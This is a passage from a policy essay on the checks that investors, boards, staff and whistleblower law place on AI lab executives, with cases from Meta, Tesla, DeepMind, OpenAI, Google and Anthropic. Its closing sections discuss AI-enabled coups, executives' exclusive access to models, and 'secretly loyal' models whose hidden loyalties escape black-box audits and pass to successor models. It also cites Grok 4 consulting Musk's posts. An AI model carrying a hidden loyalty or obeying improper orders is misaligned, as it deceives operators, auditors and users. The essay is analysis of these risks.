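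The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) values the settlement at up to $17.1 billion. Meta has to pay only $12.19 billion of this, over ten years, unless other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Mint's *Meta shares jump 4% as Facebook parent settles major teen addiction lawsuit* (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose 4 percent on the news. Investors probably welcomed the end of an uncertain case.

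Three months earlier, the proposal to link executives' pay to child safety had received 3.4 percent of Meta shareholders' votes. The states forced Meta to change its products. Shareholders did not have the votes to demand those changes, and most did not want to.

### Musk's pay and the move to Texas

A Tesla shareholder with nine shares once persuaded a court to cancel the largest pay award in corporate history. In 2018 Tesla's board and a majority of its disinterested shareholders approved options for Musk in 12 instalments, each for 1 percent of the company's shares. Tesla had met all the targets for these instalments by early 2023, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025).

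Tesla shareholder Richard Tornetta argued that Elon Musk had in effect negotiated his pay award with himself. Delaware's Court of Chancery agreed in 2024, finding that Musk controlled Tesla, although he owned only about 22 percent of it, and that he had not shown the award of about $56 billion to be fair. Tesla's shareholders approved the award again that June, but the judge ruled that a second vote could not make it valid.

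The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025. It held that cancelling the whole award was the wrong remedy because it would have left Musk with nothing for six years of work. Tornetta received $1 in damages. The court also replaced his lawyers' $345 million fee with four times the value of their hours, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*.

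Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains that the court avoided deciding whether the award was fair or whether the second vote had approved it, so the appeal doesn't prove that the pay was reasonable. The justices had "varying views" on whether anyone had broken a duty, according to Morris James (2026). But Musk kept his options, and lawyers who consider financing a similar case can expect a smaller fee.

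Musk had already moved SpaceX's legal home to Texas, a friendlier state, in 2024. Hals reported for Reuters that other companies left Delaware or considered leaving after that year's ruling. SpaceX's rules would have kept a shareholder like Tornetta from suing. An investor or group must hold 3 percent of the company's shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to bring a derivative suit. They must also prove that the breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law, so a merely careless decision to release a dangerous model would not qualify.

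Shareholders can put most proposals to a vote only if they have held the same 3 percent for at least six months and solicit support from the holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power. The shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 percent, so they would have to ask Musk for his support.

Most disputes between SpaceX and its shareholders must go to a specialist Texas court, or to arbitration if that court cannot hear them, and shareholders cannot bring class actions. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes these restrictions as among the most comprehensive a major company has adopted when going public. Arbitration is usually private. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's board came from sworn testimony, which a private hearing would have kept out of view.

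xAI gave up its public-benefit status even before SpaceX bought it. Musk had set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing the change. At the time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. A year later, one of his own lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing.

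There is no public record of an xAI investor objecting when the company gave up its public-benefit status. The change suggests that a public-benefit purpose lasts only while the people with the votes want it, unless someone outside the company can defend it. OpenAI could not have changed its legal form so quietly, because two attorneys general had to review its plan.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

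Founders can also lose control to a parent company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Google promised them that it would create an ethics board and would not use their technology for military purposes. The founders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure for DeepMind.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's talks to gain independence from Google's parent company, Alphabet, had failed. DeepMind's leaders had proposed a structure similar to a nonprofit's because they thought that a single company should not control a technology as powerful as the one they hoped to build. Alphabet, which paid for their research, rejected the proposal.

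Alphabet could enforce its refusal because, unlike OpenAI's old board, it owned all of the lab and supplied its money and computing power. According to DeepMind's accounts for 2019, its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debts. Hassabis and his colleagues stayed. If they had resigned, they would have had to leave their existing work behind and find billions elsewhere.

This is one of the clearest cases of a private check defeating a lab's leaders, and it served Alphabet's commercial interests. The founders wanted to limit what their owner could do with the technology, not to take more risks. In 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined lab's most urgent job was to build competitive products. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis was one of two executives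 who signed the post explaining the new policy.

Alphabet's defenders can reasonably argue that independence might have left Hassabis with fewer restraints. A new board could have been friendly to the founders and dependent on them for information, as OpenAI's was. A large listed company has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect, and it can dismiss the head of a subsidiary without risking the whole business. But nobody at Alphabet has a duty to put public safety first, so Alphabet restrains recklessness at the lab only when it would hurt the company.

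Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold supervoting shares that together carry just over half of the company's votes. Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote them, just as Meta's other shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg.

### What OpenAI's investors asked for

Investors who lack the votes to control a company can still set conditions when it needs their money. OpenAI once told investors it would be wise to think of their stake "in the spirit of a donation". By 2024 it needed far more capital, and its investors wanted ordinary returns.

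In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Several news organisations reported that investors could ask for their money back, or turn their investment into debt, if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. Reuters had reported that the deal depended on removing the cap on investors' profits.

The next round, in March 2025, set a shorter deadline. The Japanese investment company SoftBank led a commitment of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI met the deadline, and SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December.

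These conditions put much more pressure on the nonprofit's board than on Altman, who also wanted the restructuring. He could truthfully tell the directors that refusing might cost the company billions. The investors used their leverage to remove a limit on their own profits, and none of the reported terms required safety tests, outside evaluators or a stronger board.

OpenAI's investors did not get everything in the original plan. Under pressure from Delaware and California, the company kept the nonprofit in control, and SoftBank paid anyway. Investors evidently cared more about uncapped returns than about who appointed the directors, so they would plausibly also accept stricter safety terms if a government insisted. A lead investor could demand such terms itself with the same kind of clause, for example by releasing half the money only after outside experts had tested the lab's next model.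 So far, investors have had little reason to do this, since they would bear the cost of a delay and share the benefit with everyone else.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Even in companies with no controlling founder, directors rarely fire the chief executive. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Luke Taylor found that large American companies forced out about 2 percent of their chief executives a year. His model could match this rate only if boards behaved as if each dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million. He concluded that most of that amount reflected directors' reluctance to act rather than a real cost to shareholders.

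The true rate is higher, because companies often describe a dismissal as a retirement. To get around this, Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen compared departures at companies that had done well with those at companies that had done badly in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021). They estimated that poor performance caused between 38 and 55 percent of all departures. Boards therefore restrain chief executives more often than official announcements suggest, at least when profits or share prices fall.

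Supervoting shares weaken the link between poor performance and a chief executive's departure. *What's in a Vote?* (Scott Smart, Ramabhadran Thirumalai and Chad Zutter, 2008) compared companies with one and two classes of shares. Some kinds of departure were less common at companies with two classes, and poor performance made a departure more likely only at companies with one. Founders who keep control may also be better managers, which would explain part of the lower rate but would not easily explain why poor performance made no difference at companies with two classes.

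Founders without control often lose their jobs. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years. Four in five of those who gave up the job did so under pressure. Investors in young companies can remove a founder, and supervoting shares are largely a defence against this.

That defence can fail when a company lacks supporters or money. Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in 2017 after five large investors demanded it, although he and his allies held most of the votes. Adam Neumann gave up control of the office company WeWork in 2019 after investors refused to buy its shares at a price near the one he wanted. He reportedly joined the other directors in voting for his own departure. Musk and Zuckerberg are much less likely to be forced out this way while investors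 are eager to fund them.

All of this research measures how boards respond to financial results, so it does not show whether directors would dismiss a chief executive whose products sold well but whose safety record was poor. Taylor's figures give reason to expect that they would hesitate, since a board that tolerates visible losses will probably tolerate a risk that has not yet caused losses.

### Patience against discipline

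Supporters of founder control say it lets a company make long-term decisions even if its share price falls. Meta is their best example. Its shares fell to about $93 in November 2022, when many investors thought Zuckerberg was wasting money on virtual reality. They could not replace him, and by July 2025 the price had reached $773. A chief executive without such control might have been removed before the shares recovered.

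Shareholders still had some influence without votes, because a low share price hurts a founder's fortune and makes it harder to pay employees in stock. Zuckerberg cut about 11,000 jobs in November 2022, weeks after the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking for large reductions in staff and spending. The recovery did not show that the virtual-reality spending was justified; that division has lost more than $70 billion since late 2020.

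A founder's patience helps AI safety only if the founder uses it for caution. Meta's shares fell 11 percent in a day in October 2025 after it forecast higher spending on AI. Investors were pushing for restraint, though out of concern for profits, and founder control let Meta keep spending to speed up its AI development.

Investors discipline a company mainly through lawsuits, disclosure and the price it pays for capital. Lawsuits have produced documents and some useful reforms, but SpaceX's rules show how far a founder can limit lawsuits in advance. Disclosure is harder to avoid. Before going public, SpaceX had to tell investors that it had found deficiencies in its financial controls, that it was still integrating xAI and that Musk could run competing businesses.

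Investors bought a record $75 billion of SpaceX shares at $135 each, a price the company had fixed in advance, even though Musk would keep about 82 percent of the votes, Asianet Newsable reported. Smart and his colleagues found that companies with two share classes traded at lower prices than similar companies with one, so founders may pay something for control. But a lower price restrains a chief executive only if the company struggles to raise the money it needs, and SpaceX had no such difficulty.

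A time limit on founder control would keep some of its benefits. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with two share classes were worth more than similar companies when they first listed, but that the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. Railpen cites research of this kind in its case against Meta's structure, which dates from before the company's 2012 listing. A seven-year limit would protect a founder during the period when independence seems to help most. Under SpaceX's charter, by contrast, the right to elect most of the board lasts until no Class B shares remain.

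## Staff petitions, resignations and whistleblowing

Most employees of a founder-controlled company have even less voting power than its outside investors, but the chief executive needs employees to build and run models. They can pressure the chief executive by objecting, resigning or disclosing what they know.

An objection alone puts little pressure on a chief executive. A petition takes up managers' time and, if it leaks, may put off customers and recruits, but it matters mainly as a warning that some of the signatories might leave. A resignation takes away skill and unwritten knowledge, sometimes to a rival, but one departure rarely hurts a large lab, and it also rids the chief executive of a critic. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970): the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to go, so fewer remain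 to complain.

A single employee with a document can alert directors, a regulator or the public, who may have powers that staff lack. But disclosure works only if the employee knows something that outsiders don't and the recipients can act on it. The employee also takes a large personal risk, because the company may fire or sue them.

### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts pick out objects in drone footage. The press found out in March 2018. Gizmodo (2018) reported that nearly 4,000 employees signed an internal petition asking Google to cancel the contract at once and adopt a policy against military work, and that about a dozen resigned. Fortune (2021) put the signatories at roughly 4 percent of the workforce.

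On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. According to The Intercept (2018), Google would still work on the project until March 2019, and it did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts. Days later it published AI principles. Data Center Dynamics reported that these ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Staff had won substantial concessions, but not the general ban they had asked for.

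Greene had told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) revealed that managers expected $15 million over 18 months, rising to $250 million a year, and hoped the work would help them win a $10 billion cloud contract. Google withdrew from the bidding for that contract in October 2018, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Even $250 million was only about 0.2 percent of its parent Alphabet's annual revenue, so Google could easily afford the concession.

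The Pentagon lost little when Google left Project Maven. The Intercept (2019) reported that a new contractor took over the project and ran some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. The Next Web names Palantir as Google's successor and reports that Maven has since grown from a few million dollars to $13 billion. The protesters changed what Google did but had no influence over its competitors.

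Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. By 2021 the company was pursuing another Pentagon cloud contract, and in 2022 it won a share of the work. It removed the pledge in February 2025, weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). No staff protest reversed the decision. The pledge was a company policy that management could rewrite at will, and employees had no right to enforce it.

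### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity (shares or similar units they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said he had risked about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

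Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature. About a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise.

Very few people achieved this, and it has lasted, as far as outsiders know. They succeeded partly because they had documents that anyone could understand. The terms also threatened the savings of every employee, including those with no interest in AI safety, so Altman could not dismiss the complaint as the view of a faction. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by dropping the terms, except some control over its critics.

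In June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes them as current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed.

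The signatories said AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. No frontier lab is known to have accepted all four demands, though legislators later took up parts of them.

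Google DeepMind faced a similar dispute in 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, filed a formal internal disclosure in September about a lifelong ban on criticism, but said that nothing changed. After resigning, he posted the clause online on 21 October, and a former colleague described her own contract to the BBC. Nine days after his post, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google soon dropped the lifelong restriction for new employees but left existing contracts unchanged.

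### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

Early in 2026 the US defence department insisted that AI suppliers let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. The department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

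Employees of rival labs took Anthropic's side. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI staff had written to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, and that a separate open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", had started with about 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Its signers asked both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, and Fortune (2026) later counted nearly 900. Some employees also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A coalition of unions and other groups made a similar request to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

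OpenAI signed anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman apologised for a deal he called sloppy and opportunistic, and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Nolan that the portion OpenAI published seemed to guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. Staff probably contributed to this partial retreat, but nobody can separate their influence from the customers'.

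Google's employees achieved less. When news of the company's own classified contract leaked in April, nearly 600 people signed a letter opposing it, and the total later reached about 1,000. They argued that Google should refuse all classified work because it could not see or stop what happened on classified networks. Google went ahead and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, left in June. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reported that Kirsch and the research engineer Sofia Liguori left in October.

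Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, describes several reasons why Google had less to fear than in 2018. Layoffs had made employees more cautious. Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Many employees did not know about the contract. Google could also say that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's treatment showed what might happen to a company that refused.

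Some DeepMind employees in Britain are trying to unionise to make their pressure permanent. They want Google to restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Some have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop improving products such as Gemini. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily. On 12 November the unions applied to a government committee that can order a ballot of roughly 1,000 staff, Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported.

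If staff won the ballot, Google would have to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Those talks would not cover business strategy or corporate governance, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Organisers could present an individual's right to refuse a project as a working condition, but Google disputes that they can bargain over contracts and technologies. A recognised union would still give staff elected representatives, legal protection for organising and a communication channel that management could not shut down.

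### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now leads another lab.

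OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. A petition that a chief executive's company helped to word is poor evidence that staff can restrain that executive. The letter also made no demands of any company that week, and it supported a position that Altman was already presenting to White House officials.

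The signatories had a good reason to address the government. They said that no lab could risk slowing down alone. If they were right, even employees who could make their own chief executive slow down would mostly be letting another lab take the lead. Their argument supports the case for public oversight, and they know the labs well.

Washington has been slow to respond. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced five days before the letter, would require risk plans, incident reports and independent reviews. In September its sponsor was still hoping for a November hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's measures would help a government judge when to slow development but would not slow it themselves.

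### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. He acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

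One objection to treating Coxon as a whistleblower is that he revealed no hidden misconduct, such as a falsified test or a broken rule. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report, says he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought no company could build systems like Anthropic's responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's trustees and directors already knew about its plans, so his resignation gave them nothing to investigate.

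Coxon's statement still has value, even though the objection is correct. He said that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they soften for the press. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger's admission is harder to dismiss than Coxon's warning because Hubinger is a senior employee who still works there.

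Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a call for the whole industry to slow down. He had made similar appeals before, so the timing is weak evidence that Coxon influenced him. There is no sign that Anthropic delayed a model because Coxon left.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for employees of frontier labs. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish these employees for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports.

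The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the law's transparency rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The transparency rules require large labs to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a chief executive who let a model skip a review that the framework requires could be breaking the law. An employee with evidence of this would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

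Large labs must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer it accuses. The board can therefore learn of a problem without relying on the chief executive.

SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon, because he trained models rather than managing their risks and made his case on social media. The law's special protections do not cover contractors, or statements to journalists or the public. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected crimes or other legal violations to the government, so a model trainer who reported a breach of SB 53 would have some protection. Neither law protects an employee who publicly calls a lawful strategy reckless.

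Liguori's case would fall outside SB 53 for similar reasons, and she worked in London. British law cancels any part of a contract that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure about matters such as crimes or dangers to health and safety. One DeepMind employee, quoted by IBTimes UK, doubted that Google could enforce its lifelong ban but thought it would still intimidate people.

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover current and former employees as well as contractors, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger, even if that failure broke no other federal law. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on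 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then. Democrats, who will control both chambers of the next Congress, could reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found them eager to investigate AI companies. Saxena reported that the FRONTIER Act would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's SB 53, with federal rules. If Congress replaced SB 53 without copying its whistleblower protections, employees would be worse off than they are now.

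### When staff pressure works

People who study these protests usually say they succeeded either because the staff were hard to replace or because the demand cost the company little. Both explanations fit a simple model. Suppose *n* people seriously threaten to leave, replacing each would cost *r*, bad publicity would cost *h*, and giving in would cost *d*. A chief executive who cares only about money gives in when *nr* + *h* is greater than *d*.

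The resignations over Maven were not enough on their own to make Google give up the contract. Even if replacing each of the dozen people who left cost $1 million, a generous guess, the total was $12 million, less than the $15 million Google expected from the first 18 months. Google must also have feared further departures or bad publicity. In leaked emails, Fei-Fei Li, its cloud division's chief scientist, had warned colleagues that any link with weapons would be "red meat to the media".

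| Episode | Staff involved | Cost of agreeing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Nearly 4,000 signatures, about 12 resignations | Small for Google | Contract lapsed; pledge lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | A few former employees | Almost none | OpenAI withdrew the terms |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | 13 signatures | Less control over criticism | No lab known to have agreed in full |
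| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 900 signatures | Lost contracts, possible government retaliation | OpenAI signed, then promised changes; Google signed |
| Google's classified contract, 2026 | About 1,000 signatures, a few resignations | Lost contracts, possible government retaliation | Google kept the contract |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,324 signatures | None at once | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

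Employees with scarce skills still have to convince management that they will leave together. DeepMind's researchers had scarcer skills than Google's engineers did in 2018, but they did no better in 2026. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the union, reports that the lab worries so much about losing people that it has not had layoffs in years. Yet the 2026 letter failed. The signatories amounted to about half a percent of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees, far below the 2018 share, and only a few left.

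How much the company stood to lose by agreeing explains more of these results. OpenAI dropped exit terms it barely needed at the demand of a few people, while Google rejected a demand from 1,000 that might have provoked the government to act against it. This doesn't explain every case, because OpenAI's staff won a major concession in November 2023 by threatening to leave together. There is no public case of a frontier lab's staff using such a threat to make a chief executive accept a safety measure.

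Employees may achieve more than these episodes suggest, because people write open letters mostly after quieter methods have failed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns. Such objections may stop many bad decisions before outsiders hear of them, but only if the chief executive is willing to listen.

### Shares and loyalty

Frontier labs pay employees partly in equity, which usually vests over about four years. An engineer might have $4 million in vested shares and another $2 million that she will earn if she stays. A safety delay that cuts the company's value by 10 percent would cost her $600,000. Resigning because the company didn't delay would cost her the unvested $2 million. She can care about safety and still find reasons to trust a chief executive who says the model is ready, especially if investors think the company's value depends on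 him.

Private companies can tighten this hold because they decide when employees may sell shares and who may take part. CNBC reported that until June 2024 OpenAI reserved the right to exclude former employees from its share sales, so someone who left could have valuable shares but be unable to sell them. OpenAI then promised to treat current and former staff alike.

Equity can also make employees independent. An engineer who has sold $4 million in shares can afford to resign, but a colleague with a mortgage and no savings may not be able to. Equity's hold on employees is therefore strongest just before a big share sale or stock-market listing, and weakens once they can sell. DeepMind's staff hold Alphabet stock, which they can sell on the open market and whose price hardly depends on one military contract. That may help explain why they have gone further towards a union than employees of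 OpenAI or Anthropic, although British labour law has also helped.

Some employees act against their financial interests. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he expected to lose most of his wealth, and Coxon left before his Anthropic shares had vested, according to NDTV. Others may stay loyal because they believe in a founder, even without a financial reason. A DeepMind organiser told Steinhorn that Anthropic's employees were unusually devoted to Amodei, though some were becoming interested in organising over the concentration of power there. This is a rival's second-hand impression, but employees' loyalty matters more at Anthropic than elsewhere. If Mowshowitz has read its prospectus correctly, the founders need the employees' agreement to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and those employees would be voting on a dispute that could change the value of their own shares.

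## Whether staff keep their leverage when AI does the lab's work

Employees who refuse to work can restrain a chief executive only while the lab needs them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end that need. They mainly discuss how a small group might seize control of a country, but they also consider the heads of AI companies, and their central argument applies directly to staff pressure.

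### How AI could replace cooperation

Even dictators depend on other people. A general needs soldiers, a president needs officials and a chief executive needs engineers. If enough of them refuse an outrageous order, it fails. Leaders know this and mostly avoid giving such orders, so the check works even when nobody visibly resists.

AI that can do the staff's work removes their check on the chief executive, who no longer has to persuade, pay or frighten people to get the work done. Whoever controls the AI gains the power that the staff lose. A head of government could use AI in the same way.

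The argument holds at a lab only if AI can do every task the project needs. If people still perform one essential task, they can stop the project by refusing to do it. The AI systems must also obey improper orders, and the chief executive must keep enough control of them that directors or staff cannot switch them off.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access. A lab's leaders can use a new model before anyone outside, perhaps with more computing power and fewer safeguards than customers will get. In a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, a chief executive could have thousands of agents work on contracts, draft appeals to investors and look for weaknesses in the directors' case, while the directors had a law firm and an older public model. Safety precautions can widen this gap. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, it kept a capability that most outsiders lacked. The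 restriction may well have been right, but the gap it created is a reason to give independent parties access too, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users, and names an AI company's executive as one possible beneficiary. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Employees cannot refuse to take part in a scheme they don't know about, and a secretly loyal model that helped build its successor could pass the loyalty on.

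Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These loyalties can escape black-box audits, in which testers see only the model's outputs. This is good evidence that the technique works, but not that any executive has used it. Auditors who could inspect the training data and the model's internal workings would have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty, and a board could insist on that access.

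The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that it was searching for Elon Musk's posts. xAI said Grok had been looking for its maker's opinions, and the company changed Grok's instructions. If that explanation is right, nobody planted the behaviour, and it falls outside Forethought's definition. Users could spot it easily because Grok displayed its searches, but a deliberate loyalty would be better hidden.

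### Five hundred researchers, then twenty

Suppose a lab has 600 researchers and a project needs at least 500 of them. It takes 101 refusals to stop the project. If AI then takes over most of the work, and the project needs only 20 people from a team of 24, five refusals are enough. In general, stopping a project that needs *k* people from a team of *N* takes *N* − *k* + 1 refusals.

By this count, automation gives each remaining researcher more leverage. Five people can agree in a single conversation, but 101 need an organised campaign, which management will probably notice.

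However, the chief executive chooses the 24. Suppose 150 of the original 600 would refuse to work on a model they thought reckless. When the project needed 500 people, the other 450 were too few, so she had to listen to the objectors. Now she can pick her whole team from the 450. If she picked at random, she would have about a three in four chance of getting at least five objectors. To avoid them, she needs to know roughly who they are, and signed open letters would help her.

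If AI reduces the number of people a lab depends on, the lab can also keep them loyal for less money. Promising $50 million each to 24 people would cost $1.2 billion, while the same promise to 600 would cost $30 billion. AI can also make staff easier to replace. If agents can keep the project going for a month while the lab finds replacements, even five refusals may only delay it.

### What the labs' figures measure

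Published figures suggest that labs still need far more than 20 researchers, but that AI is quickly taking over their work. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50 percent for new code at Google. These shares don't measure who decided what the code should do or who checked it, so a lab could reach 100 percent and still need most of its researchers.

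Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a better guide because it covers more than code. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages.

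OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

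Both companies say that people still decide what to research. This is only modest reassurance about staff leverage, because setting priorities takes far fewer people than carrying them out. A chief executive and a dozen senior colleagues could set the direction of a large lab. If AI takes over execution first, the remaining staff will be those closest to the chief executive, because AI will have replaced the much larger group whose refusal to work matters.

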